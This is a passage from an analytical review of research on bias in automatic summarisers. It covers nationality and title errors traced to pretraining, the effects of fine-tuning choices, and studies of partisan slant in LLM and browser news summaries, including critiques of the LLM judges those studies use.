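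The correlation does not prove that pretraining caused the errors, because fine-tuning could have taught or strengthened the same links. XSum is also news text, in which people with Japanese names are usually Japanese. When the researchers fine-tuned BART on CNN/DailyMail and on New York Times articles instead, the correlations with the pretrained model were higher, at 0.91 and 0.94. This makes it less likely that XSum alone caused the errors, but all three collections are English-language news and may contain similar links.

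### Why copying protects PEGASUS

PEGASUS makes far fewer of these errors because it copies more of the text. The sequences it copies from a biography average 8.53 words, compared with 2.04 for BART. If a summariser copies "is a former athlete from France", it copies the correct nationality too. BART instead began a new phrase about where the athlete was born. The source didn't give a birthplace, so the model generated one associated with the name.

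Copying may not explain the whole difference, since PEGASUS also had weaker links between names and countries to begin with. A comparison of three ways of fine-tuning BART on XSum separates these factors better because all three start from the same pretrained model. Standard fine-tuning updates every weight, adapter tuning adds small new layers and trains only those, and the third method trains only the final layer of the decoder.

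| Fine-tuning method | Average copied run, in words | Wrong, Americas | Wrong, Europe | Wrong, Asia | Wrong, Africa | Wrong, all | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.05 | 2.83% | 13.08% | 27.10% | 3.66% | 12.87% | 36.38 |
| Adapters | 1.72 | 2.06% | 8.14% | 12.76% | 1.37% | 6.71% | 35.11 |
| Last decoder layer | 4.67 | 0.71% | 3.04% | 11.58% | 1.03% | 4.55% | 32.63 |

Adapters roughly halve the errors, from 12.87% to 6.71%, even though the model with adapters copies slightly less than the standard one, so copying is not the only thing that prevents errors. Training only the last layer reduces the errors further, but the summaries copy more and match the human-written ones less well.

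The errors still follow a similar pattern, with Asian names causing the most under every method, followed by European names. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the distribution across countries does not change, but this is a little too strong. The error rate for Asian names is 2.1 times the European rate with standard fine-tuning, 1.6 times with adapters and 3.8 times when only the last layer is trained. A method that reduces total errors can therefore make the remaining ones more uneven.

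Changing fewer of the pretrained weights reduces errors that come from pretraining, probably because full fine-tuning on XSum teaches the model to add facts that are missing from the source, and pretraining then determines which facts it adds. Consistent with this, fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail or the New York Times instead reduced error rates to single figures for every country, while the ranking of the countries still matched the pretrained model. In TempoSum, PEGASUS also gave outdated titles much more often on BBC articles, where the XSum version was used, than on CNN articles.

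Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024) found in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* that adapters also made BART's summaries of political tweets less biased than standard fine-tuning did, but that differences between models still mainly reflected the models' bias before fine-tuning.

### Two tasks where fine-tuning data matters more

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for programs that sort text into categories. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, which was pretrained on the same text as BART but built to analyse text rather than write summaries. The tasks were to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography, and to decide whether a Wikipedia editor's comment was toxic.

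For occupations, they measured bias by comparing how often the program correctly identified people whose biographies used "she" and people whose biographies used "he", after removing the pronouns themselves:

$$\text{bias}_y = \frac{\text{share of "she" biographies in occupation } y \text{ identified correctly}}{\text{share of "he" biographies in occupation } y \text{ identified correctly}}$$

A score of 1 means equal treatment. If the program recognised 60% of the surgeons described as "she" and 78% of those described as "he", the score would be 0.77.

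Before fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues then added random noise to the model's word vectors, removed gender associations from those vectors, or skipped pretraining. None of this changed the final gaps in the occupation task much. Even without pretraining, the gaps for each occupation correlated at 0.93 with those of the normal model. Surgeons described as "he" remained 1.3 times as likely to be identified correctly as those described as "she", however strongly the researchers removed gender associations beforehand.

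A regression suggested that the bias came mainly from the fine-tuning biographies. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation corresponded to a 6.5% increase in the score. Reducing the pretrained model's gender association by as much as the removal method did for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5%. The pretrained model had more effect in the toxicity task, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

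However, the bias hardly changed when Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns for each occupation in the fine-tuning data. Removing every comment that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people reduced bias in the toxicity task only when the model had no pretraining. The pretrained model still classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Pretraining can therefore supply an association missing from the fine-tuning data, as seems to happen with names in summaries.

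Steed and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to tasks other than classification. A classifier can output only the labels it was fine-tuned on, and the occupation task provides hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies. XSum provides no comparable training on Naoki Tsukahara's nationality. A model that writes free text can also produce a country, title or person that no fine-tuning example linked with the name.

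### Pretraining on nonsense

If summarisers do not need the knowledge of the world they gain in pretraining, developers could avoid the biases that come with it by pretraining on meaningless text. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, tried this with a small version of T5, a sequence-to-sequence model from Google. They made up 5,000 three-letter "words", such as "aaa" and "baa", and combined them at random into sentences and documents. They pretrained the model to perform simple operations on these documents, such as copying the sentence that contained a certain keyword, and then fine-tuned it to summarise using 10,000 real articles.

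The table shows the ROUGE-1 scores. The nonsense and Wikipedia versions used the same pretraining tasks. Google's standard T5 had much more pretraining.

| Pretraining | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 15.5 |
| Nonsense words | 35.2 | 20.4 |
| Wikipedia | 34.1 | 22.3 |
| Standard T5 | 39.4 | 29.2 |

On CNN/DailyMail, pretraining on nonsense worked slightly better than pretraining on Wikipedia and gave 86% of the improvement from standard pretraining. On XSum it gave only 36%. Krishna and colleagues report 95% and 37%, but the first figure averages results from one of these news collections with results from basketball reports, and the second averages results from one of them with results from film reviews.

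During pretraining, the model seems to have learned mainly how to copy. Training it to restore a damaged document by writing out both the intact and the missing words led to a score of 34.5 on CNN/DailyMail. When it had to write only the missing words, and so had nothing to copy, the score fell to 10.2, about the same as without pretraining. This fits the results on nationality, where there were fewer errors after fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail, which encourages copying, than after fine-tuning on XSum.

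Krishna and colleagues did not test whether models associate names with particular claims, and a model can do so despite a high ROUGE score. A model pretrained on nonsense cannot have learned anything about Biden before fine-tuning, but it could still learn an old title for him from the real articles used in fine-tuning. Cheang and colleagues found outdated claims in summaries from a model with no pretraining.

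### Pretraining on partisan text

The most direct way to test whether pretraining text affects a later task is to change only that text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this by continuing RoBERTa's pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. They then fine-tuned every version on the same examples with the same settings, so any consistent difference between versions must come from the partisan text.

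They first checked whether the text had changed the model's views, using a questionnaire of 62 political statements that gives scores from −10 to 10. On social issues, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side. Most other shifts were small.

Differences between the versions survived fine-tuning. The left-leaning versions were generally better at detecting hate speech against minority groups, and the right-leaning ones were generally better at detecting hate speech against men or white people. For hate speech against black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.93 and the one trained on right-leaning news scored 88.81. The corresponding scores for the versions trained on Reddit posts were 89.84 and 88.03.

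When detecting misinformation, the left- and right-leaning versions were each stricter with outlets from the other side. In one example, the right-leaning versions accepted a false claim by Trump about rising crime, which the left-leaning versions correctly called false. The reverse happened with a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint. These are single examples, and the versions may have been responding to the subject or the style rather than the politician's name.

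The results of Feng and colleagues are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues, because an influence from pretraining can survive fine-tuning and still be much smaller than the influence of the fine-tuning data. In both studies the fine-tuning task was classification, and the differences Feng and colleagues found between versions were mostly only one or two points.

### When the old association wins

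Together, these studies suggest that an association from pretraining matters most when neither the source nor the fine-tuning data determines the answer. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of the source with newer chat models. Each test sentence contains two occupations and a pronoun, and the model must choose whom the pronoun refers to. Some sentences allow either answer, as in "The carpenter called the nurse because she was late", while the grammar of others allows only one, as in "The carpenter met the nurse and thanked her".

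The researchers compared how often a model chose each occupation with male and with female pronouns. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the average gap was 48.69 percentage points when either answer was possible and 7.30 points when the sentence allowed only one. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the gaps were 17.09 and 2.67 points. A clear source text therefore greatly reduces the effect of a stereotype but does not remove it.

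As with nationality, the pattern across occupations changed less than the size of the effect. Training on instructions, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, reduced the average gap in Mistral from 40.87 to 34.06 points, but the gaps for individual occupations before and after this training had a correlation of 0.99. Ceron and colleagues similarly found that OLMo 3 leaned the same way on each policy issue before and after this kind of training, although the strength of its positions changed.

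In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and structure, so shared pretraining text may not be the only cause of the similarity.

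Some biases come mainly from later training. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), pretrained models almost never follow cues such as an answer suggested by the user, and the training that turns them into assistants makes the underlying signal three to five times stronger. The columnists that summarisers add are another example of a bias that comes mainly from later training.

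### From nationality to politicians

A name such as Naoki Tsukahara mainly indicates that the person is probably Japanese, while "Joe Biden" refers to one man who appears often in the model's training data. Ladhak and colleagues repeated their test with names from a list that did not come from Wikipedia, to check whether their results depended on particular people. Asian names still caused more errors than European ones, so the researchers concluded that BART had not simply memorised the people in Wikipedia. The results for individual countries are less simple. The table shows the average share of wrong summaries when names from each country appear in biographies from the 13 others.

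| Names | People from Wikipedia | Names from the other list |
|---|---|---|
| German | 12% | 4% |
| French | 18% | 3% |
| Japanese | 33% | 19% |
| Chinese | 16% | 27% |

For German, French and Japanese names, the people from Wikipedia caused more errors, as one would expect if BART had learned about some of them individually. For Chinese names, they caused fewer. The lists may also differ in how typical the names are of each country, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fame. The Vietnamese results are identical in both tests, so they add no evidence.

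If knowledge of individuals adds to the effect, associations with presidents could be stronger than any in this test. Other differences suggest a weaker effect. A biography may mention a nationality only once or twice, while a news article about a president may repeat the title many times. Zhou and Tan's abstractive models were also fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, which kept errors about nationality low. Wrong titles can still appear under these conditions, as in their "Vice President Joe Biden" errors, but these could have come from either pretraining or fine-tuning, since the fine-tuning articles also date from Biden's vice-presidency.

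Combining the designs of Feng and Itzhak would directly test whether associations from pretraining survive fine-tuning. Researchers could invent two politicians, so that BART has no earlier knowledge of them, and continue pretraining two copies of the model, each on a different version of the same news articles. In one version, the first politician is a vice-president and the second a senator, and in the other they swap offices. Researchers would then fine-tune each copy separately on XSum and on CNN/DailyMail, neither of which mentions these politicians. All four summarisers would then summarise new articles in which both politicians have become president.

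If the association survives, each politician's old title will appear more often in summaries from the copy of the model that learned it. The difference should be larger after fine-tuning on XSum if old associations enter summaries because the model writes freely. Repeating the experiment with 10, 100 and 1,000 mentions of each politician would show how much fame matters. This approach would also take much less compute than pretraining a model from scratch, although a short period of extra training may not leave as strong an association as years of news about a real president.

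## Partisan slant in summaries, from BART to current models

A name-replacement test changes only one name in an article. Studies of partisan slant test more broadly whether summaries lean towards the left or the right, or towards Democrats or Republicans. Without an altered copy of the article, they need another reference for a neutral summary, such as the mix of opinions in the source. They also need to score the politics of thousands of texts, and nearly all use another language model to do so. Their results conflict, and much of the disagreement comes from the references and the scoring rather than from the summarisers.

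### Tweets from both sides

In their study of political tweets, Huang and colleagues started with 1,967 tweets labelled left-leaning or right-leaning. They made 300 sets of 20 tweets: 100 with equal numbers from each side, 100 with three-quarters from the left and 100 with three-quarters from the right. On their definition, a fair summary keeps the proportions of its source. A classifier based on RoBERTa labels each sentence of the summary left or right, and the bias score is

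$$\text{bias} = \frac{(T_L - T_R) - (S_L - S_R)}{2}$$

T_L and T_R are the shares of left and right tweets in the source, and S_L and S_R are the shares of left and right sentences in the summary. Each pair adds to 1, so the score is T_L − S_L. For a balanced set of tweets, a score of −0.29 means 79% of the summary's sentences are left-leaning.

Converted in this way, the scores for the large version of BART look like this:

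| Training for the task | Left share of summary, source 50% left | Source 75% left | Source 25% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 68% | 48% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 79% | 91% | 72% |
| Adapters | 55% | 70% | 44% |
| Prefix tuning | 58% | 58% | 45% |
| Last decoder layer | 66% | 83% | 64% |

Prefix tuning leaves the model's weights alone and trains a set of extra vectors that go in front of the input.

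Before any fine-tuning, BART moved every mixture of left- and right-leaning tweets towards an even split, but it shrank a right-wing majority more than a left-wing one. The other eight models, versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, also gave the right too little space when most of the tweets came from the right. After standard fine-tuning, BART turned sets of tweets that were three-quarters right-leaning into summaries that were almost three-quarters left-leaning.

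The classifier may account for part of this reversal. It was trained on tweets from the same collection as the test sets, and it labelled 92% of held-out tweets correctly. A model without fine-tuning tends to copy the tweets, so its summaries resemble the classifier's training data, whereas a fine-tuned model writes in the style of human summaries of tweets, with phrases such as "the minority". The classifier has no neutral label, so it must label even a bland sentence left or right. If it usually chooses left, fine-tuning will seem to move every model to the left.

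The results for the large version of T5 support this suspicion. After prefix tuning, the classifier labelled about 99% of the model's summary content as left-leaning, whichever mixture the model received. Such a strong political preference would be odd, since the model had shown almost no tilt on balanced sets before. More likely, the classifier was responding to some feature of the wording, or the model had stopped following its source.

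The scores also seem unstable. After standard fine-tuning on tweets about both COVID-19 and elections, Huang and colleagues' BART model scored −0.29 on balanced sets, but with either topic alone it scored only −0.07. They conclude that differences between models mainly reflect bias from before fine-tuning, but their own figures hardly support this. The rank correlation between the nine models' scores before and after standard fine-tuning is about 0.1 for balanced sets and 0.3 for right-leaning ones.

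### Default summaries and partisan ones

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, test whether a model's default summary of a news article more closely resembles the summary it writes from a pro-Democratic viewpoint or the one it writes from a pro-Republican viewpoint. They collected 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, mostly from 2022 and 2023. Four models summarised each article three times, once with no political instruction and once from each partisan viewpoint.

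To answer it, they trained one classifier to tell default summaries from pro-Democratic ones and another to tell them from pro-Republican ones. The harder the two kinds are to tell apart, the more alike they must be. The polarisation index is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$P = \text{accuracy}_{\text{Democratic}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{Republican}}$$

On abortion, the highest accuracies were 66.83% for the Democratic versions and 69.21% for the Republican ones, a difference of −2.38 points. A negative index means the default summary is closer to the Democratic version.

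| Issue | LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2 | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −4.30 | −3.51 | −2.39 | −0.96 |
| Guns | −5.21 | −1.14 | −9.49 | +1.33 |
| Healthcare | −6.14 | −2.83 | −4.14 | +0.75 |
| Immigration | −5.66 | −2.95 | −0.89 | −0.79 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −2.98 | −1.87 | −2.83 | −0.53 |

Eighteen of the 20 results are negative. The largest, PaLM 2's −9.49 on guns, is a percentage-point gap between two classifiers. It does not mean that 9.49% of the summaries were slanted or that they contained 9.49% more Democratic content.

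Vicuna's average index is −0.04, close to neutral, although it is a further-trained version of LLaMA, which has the strongest average tilt. Vicuna may have largely ignored the partisan instructions, which would leave the index with almost nothing to measure. The lowest accuracies on abortion were 52.3% and 53.26%, when guessing would give 50%. These are probably Vicuna's, because their difference matches its index for that topic, so its partisan summaries were apparently hard to tell from its default ones.

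A negative index can also arise without any slant in the default summary. The articles might lean towards the Democrats, since Vijay and colleagues did not balance them by outlet, and a faithful summary would then resemble the Democratic version. Or the model might exaggerate more when it imitates a Republican. The index does not measure how a summary differs from its article, so it cannot separate these possibilities.

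Vijay and colleagues also argue that the models share their biases. On average, the models' most partisan words overlapped by 55% for the Democratic summaries and 52% for the Republican ones, but these averages include each model's perfect overlap with itself. Without it, they fall to 40.5% and 36.65%. A classifier trained on one model's summaries was right 55% to 58% of the time on that model's summaries, but only about 53% of the time on another model's. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the classifiers did little better than guessing in either case, but about half of their small advantage carried over from one model to another.

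### Several accounts of one event

A summary based on several outlets has to divide its space between them. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang and colleagues use 181 news events, each covered by at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning outlet. The labels come from AllSides, a company that rates the politics of US media. For one test, they gave the models equal numbers of articles from each group and used a classifier to label the summaries' content. They expected a third of the content to fall into each group.

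The table shows the smallest and largest model from each family:

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |

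Ten of the 13 models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning content. The exceptions were the smallest Gemma and the two smallest Qwen models. Huang and colleagues describe this as consistent with Vijay and colleagues' findings, but the findings match only in showing that summaries are not neutral. Vijay and colleagues found a tilt towards the Democrats, strongest in a LLaMA model, whereas every Llama 3 model that Huang and colleagues tested leaned right.

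All 13 models also seem to underrepresent the centre, which never gets more than 22.3%. An even split is the right baseline only if the classifier would also divide the source articles evenly. It learned from whole articles, and a sentence from a summary contains much less evidence. Many sentences in a news report, such as one giving the result of a vote, take no side. A classifier that rarely chooses "centre" for short texts would find too little centrist content in any model's summaries.

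The comparison between models is more reliable because they all received the same articles and scoring. A classifier with a constant tilt to the right would make every model look more right-wing but would not create the gap between the largest Gemma and the smallest Qwen. The classifier could still contribute to that gap if it reacted to differences in style.

Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, avoid political labels for summaries altogether. They took 1,018 events that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets had all covered, and asked four models for a neutral summary of the centrist report. They then turned each summary into a vector and measured its similarity to the left-leaning and right-leaning articles on the same event:

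$$\text{tilt} = \cos(v_{\text{summary}}, v_{\text{right}}) - \cos(v_{\text{summary}}, v_{\text{left}})$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a positive tilt means the summary is closer to the right-leaning article.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the furthest right of the four models, by a small margin. Its average tilt exceeded GPT-4o mini's by 0.005, DeepSeek-V3's by 0.004 and Qwen 2.5's by 0.003, or 0.14, 0.10 and 0.08 standard deviations. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, Gemini's summary is further right than GPT-4o mini's in about 56% of events, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. The other three models did not differ significantly from one another.

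Similar vectors can reflect shared facts, quotations or style as well as shared politics. A right-leaning outlet, for example, might have covered an event in more detail. This affects all four models equally, so the study can rank them but cannot show which, if any, is neutral. Zhang and colleagues also contradict themselves on whether the better summaries lean left or right, so that part of the study cannot support a conclusion.

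### Do current models move towards the centre?

The four newest systems in the studies so far are small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The models summarised 1,000 articles, with equal numbers labelled left, centre and right. For each article, they wrote one faithful summary and three more that they were instructed to make left-wing, centrist or right-wing. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary.

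The table shows how often its label matched the article's label, for the faithful summaries, or the instruction, for the others:

| Model | Faithful | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
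| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |

Most of the mismatches were summaries that Gemini labelled centrist. Kennedy and colleagues call this "center-collapse" and suggest that safety training makes models use more cautious language, though they did not test this explanation. They think Grok 4 may adopt a political viewpoint more readily because its maker, xAI, tries to avoid refusals on controversial subjects.

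For the faithful summaries, the evidence of a move to the centre is weaker than it looks. In another part of the study, Gemini labelled 12,000 full articles, and its agreement with the AllSides labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.205. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With equal numbers of each label, p_e is one third, so Gemini must have matched the labels of about 47% of the articles. It would presumably match about the same share for summaries that preserved the slant of their articles perfectly. For the faithful summaries in the table, it matched 41% to 44%. Most of the apparent loss of slant therefore comes from Gemini's difficulty in recognising slant even in the original articles.

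The partisan instructions produced a clearer result, with every model in the table less successful at writing right-wing summaries than left-wing ones. Either the models write weaker right-wing text or Gemini is worse at recognising it, and it is impossible to tell which from a study with one judge.

### Summaries in web browsers

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* tests summaries as readers get them. In February and March 2026, its researchers opened 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets and summarised them with the built-in tools of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. GPT-5.2 then rated the political leaning of each article and each summary separately.

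All three browsers removed slant more often than they added it. On average, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, while 94.7% of neutral articles received a neutral one. Of the articles themselves, 60.8% were rated neutral, only slightly less than the 62.7% of Comet's summaries, compared with 74.8% of Edge's.

GPT-5.2 also rated each text's stance towards the two parties. The next table shows how often an article with a positive or negative stance received a more neutral summary:

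| Stance of the article | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the Democrats | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% | 34.9% |
| Against the Democrats | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33.3% |
| For the Republicans | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41.2% |
| Against the Republicans | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 22.6% |

The browsers toned down support for the Republicans almost twice as often as criticism of them. For the Democrats there was hardly any difference.

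On average, the summaries were slightly less critical of both parties than the articles were. Among articles about the Republicans, critical ones outnumbered supportive ones by five to one, so the summaries toned down about 950 critical articles (22.6% of them) but only about 340 supportive ones. On a scale from −1 (all negative) to 1 (all positive), the average stance towards the Republicans rose from −0.24 in the articles to between −0.21 and −0.20 in the summaries, and the stance towards the Democrats rose from −0.10 to between −0.07 and −0.06.

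The balance between left-leaning and right-leaning texts changed substantially only in Edge:

| Texts | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 2,919 | 2,477 | 1.18 |
| Edge summaries | 2,182 | 1,292 | 1.69 |
| Chrome summaries | 2,294 | 2,133 | 1.08 |
| Comet summaries | 2,666 | 2,469 | 1.08 |

The researchers read 20 articles and their summaries to find out why support for the Republicans faded more often. Support usually came through positive framing or one-sided quotation, which a summary can easily drop, while criticism was more often the substance of the article. Articles against the Republicans tended to consist entirely of criticism, whereas criticism of the Democrats was often a secondary theme in an article that supported the Republicans. This explanation is plausible, but 20 articles are too few to show how much of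 the gap it accounts for.

Random errors by GPT-5.2 could also produce such a gap. If it wrongly rated 175 neutral articles as favourable to the Republicans and another 175 as hostile, then rated all their summaries correctly, 21% of the articles rated favourable would seem to have been toned down even with no change in slant. The figure for those rated hostile would be only 4%, because there are many more of them. Random error is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because the same errors should create a gap for the Democrats, who also have more hostile articles than favourable ones in the sample, and there is almost none.

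Edge's summaries are usually introduced as a "clear, concise summary", but some are introduced as neutral instead. The word "neutral" appeared in this introduction for 6.6% of the articles favourable to the Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to the Democrats. Edge's summariser therefore seems to respond to the politics of an article, though the audit cannot show whether the cause is the model, Microsoft's instructions to it or something else.

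The direction also depended on the subject. Of the neutral articles about gender and diversity, 14% received a left-leaning summary and 3% a right-leaning one. The figures for immigration were 10% and 2%. In coverage of Israel and the Middle East, the browsers toned down 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. A sample with more articles about immigration and fewer about foreign news could therefore have given a different overall result.

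The audit excludes Breitbart and ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. For readers of those sites, the lack of a summary matters more than the tone one might have.

### The judges have leanings too

If a language model scores the summaries, its own errors become part of the result. In Kennedy and colleagues' test of nine models on 12,000 articles, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the AllSides label for 48% of articles. The worst, Ministral 3, matched it for 33.5%, about as often as random guessing. The commercial models chose "centre" too often, so a study that used one of them as its judge would tend to find summaries neutral. The classifier in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, by contrast, found almost no centrist content. The two studies' opposite conclusions about the centre may be due more to their judges than to the summaries.

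The labels are imperfect too. *When Bigger Isn't Better* gives each article its publisher's label, so a plain report of a court ruling counts as right-leaning if a right-leaning outlet published it. If a judge rates that report neutral, the rating counts as an error, although a careful reader might agree with it.

Errors are more of a problem when they are more common in one direction, as they often are. Zhang and colleagues had their four models label articles on five subjects and compared the number of errors towards the right and left. On a scale from −1 (all to the left) to 1 (all to the right), every model erred more often to the right on elections, with scores from 0.15 for Gemini to 0.48 for GPT-4o mini. On race and racism, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek erred more often to the left, with scores between −0.49 and −0.61. A judge with errors like these could make the slant of summaries appear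 to differ between subjects when it does not, which is a reason to be careful with the browser results on immigration and the Middle East.

Names can also affect a model used as a judge. The models in Elbouanani and colleagues' sentiment test favoured politicians of the left and centre, and a model that rates a text's stance towards Democrats or Republicans may do the same. The test did not include GPT-5.2, so the size of this effect in the browser audit is unknown.

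The audit's researchers checked GPT-5.2 against human ratings of 25 articles and their 75 summaries. For left-right slant, it agreed with a human annotator on 80% of the texts, about as often as two humans agreed with each other (79%). However, about two-thirds of all texts in the audit were rated neutral, so if the sample was similar, a judge that always answered "neutral" would have reached about 67%. GPT-5.2's F1 score, calculated to give rare categories the same weight as common ones, was only 0.47 out of 1. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring points on the five-point scale.

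Some researchers use several judges instead of one. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) had five language models rate 10,000 episodes of US news programmes, and its main conclusions were the same with each model. All five rated Fox News as more conservative than MSNBC was liberal. This rules out the quirks of a single model as an explanation, but not an error that all five share. Most of the commercial models in Kennedy and colleagues' study largely agreed with one another, yet none matched even half of the AllSides labels.

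A model's judgement can also differ from that of the readers it simulates. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had a language model remove slanted wording from liberal headlines, then tested whether conservatives trusted the new versions more. Six models simulating conservative readers all responded to the change, but real conservatives did not. Human readers responded only in a second experiment, which changed the framing of the headlines more deeply. Small wording changes that a model scores as reducing slant may therefore make no difference to the people who read the summary.

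### Why the directions disagree

Whether a summary leans left or right can depend on what it is compared with. For example, suppose an invented article has eight sentences supporting the Democrats' position on a tax bill and two supporting the Republicans', and its summary has three for the Democrats and two for the Republicans. The summary leans towards the Democrats compared with an even split, but it has moved towards the Republicans compared with the article, because their share has doubled from 20% to 40%. By the standard of the tweet study, this is a bias to the right, while the browser audit might record it as a left-leaning article with a more neutral summary.

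| Study | Reference for a neutral summary | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, tweets | The proportions of the source | Too much left-leaning content |
| Vijay and colleagues | Equally far from two partisan summaries | Closer to the Democratic one |
| Huang and colleagues, news | A third each for left, centre and right | Mostly too much right-leaning content |
| Zhang and colleagues | Equally similar to left and right coverage | Gemini slightly to the right of the others |
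| Kennedy and colleagues | The label of the article | Too many centrist summaries |
| Browser audit | The slant of the article | Less slant, with some differences between parties |

Slant also depends on whether the model summarises one article or several. With a single article, it can pass on the slant, weaken it or add to it. With several articles from different sides, it also has to select which account to follow, so the summary can be slanted even if it reports each outlet accurately. A model could easily do well on one of these tasks and badly on the other.

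Some studies measure how much slant a summary contains, and others measure how much it has gained or lost relative to the article. The two results can differ sharply. Comet's summaries contain almost as much slant as the articles, so Comet might appear biased in a study that measured only the summaries, although most of the slant comes from the newspapers.

Models also differ in slant, and the best evidence comes from comparisons within a single study, where the source and the scoring stay the same. In two of these comparisons, Google models scored furthest to the right, Gemma 3 with several outlets and Gemini 2.5 Flash with one. But PaLM 2, an older Google model, had the strongest pro-Democratic score in Vijay and colleagues' study, so the pattern may not hold for all Google models. The surplus of left-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues found in training data cannot explain why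 so many newer models seem to lean right.

### What happens to a party's name

None of these studies isolates the effect of a party's name, because in all of them texts from the left and the right differ in their arguments, facts and style as well as in the parties they mention. If a browser tones down an article that praises Republicans, the cause may be the word "Republicans", the form of the praise or the subject.

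The same problem affects the closest test from outside the United States. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise debates in the European Parliament. They extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker and compared it with the speech. The summaries represented members of left-of-centre parties better, mainly by leaving out less of what they had said rather than by misreporting them less.

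The models also tended to omit speeches from the middle of a debate and were less faithful to speakers who did not use English. If right-wing parties spoke more often in the middle, or in other languages, that could explain part of the gap between parties. Cunningham and colleagues compared members' real speeches, so the parties would still have said different things even if order and language were held constant.

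A direct test would be to have a model summarise the same debate twice, with only the party labels of two speakers swapped the second time. If a speech got less space in the summary when its speaker's label changed from Socialist to Conservative, the label would be the cause. For US news, the equivalent would be to swap "Democrats" and "Republicans" throughout an article.

Exchanging party names is harder than exchanging Trump and Biden, because a party's name is tied to its policies. An article in which Republicans demand stricter gun laws and Democrats block them contradicts most of what a model has learned, and the model may change the summary for that reason alone. Reports on procedure, such as a dispute over the date of a vote, would cause fewer contradictions. Researchers could also exchange the names of outlets. The browser audit found that neutral articles from right-leaning outlets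 received right-leaning summaries in 9% of cases and left-leaning ones in 1%. When summaries of neutral articles from left-leaning outlets gained a slant, it was almost always to the left. Attributing the same article first to Fox News and then to MSNBC would show whether the summariser was responding to the publisher or to the text.

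## When a difference caused by a name is a fault

A name-replacement test can show that a politician's name changed a summary, but not that the change was wrong. For that, it needs an argument about what a summary should be:

1. A summary should depend only on its source.
2. The two sources differ only in a name.
3. Therefore the two summaries should differ only in that name.

Zhou and Tan do not make this argument. They ask what an ideal summariser would write for the two versions of an article, and deliberately leave the question open.

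The argument has a gap. A program that leaves out everyone whose surname begins with T writes summaries that depend only on the source text, yet it treats Trump and Biden differently. To rule out such a program, the first premise has to mean that a summariser should use a name only to identify whom the text is about. Both this stricter premise and the second premise face serious objections.

### Swapped articles that cannot be true

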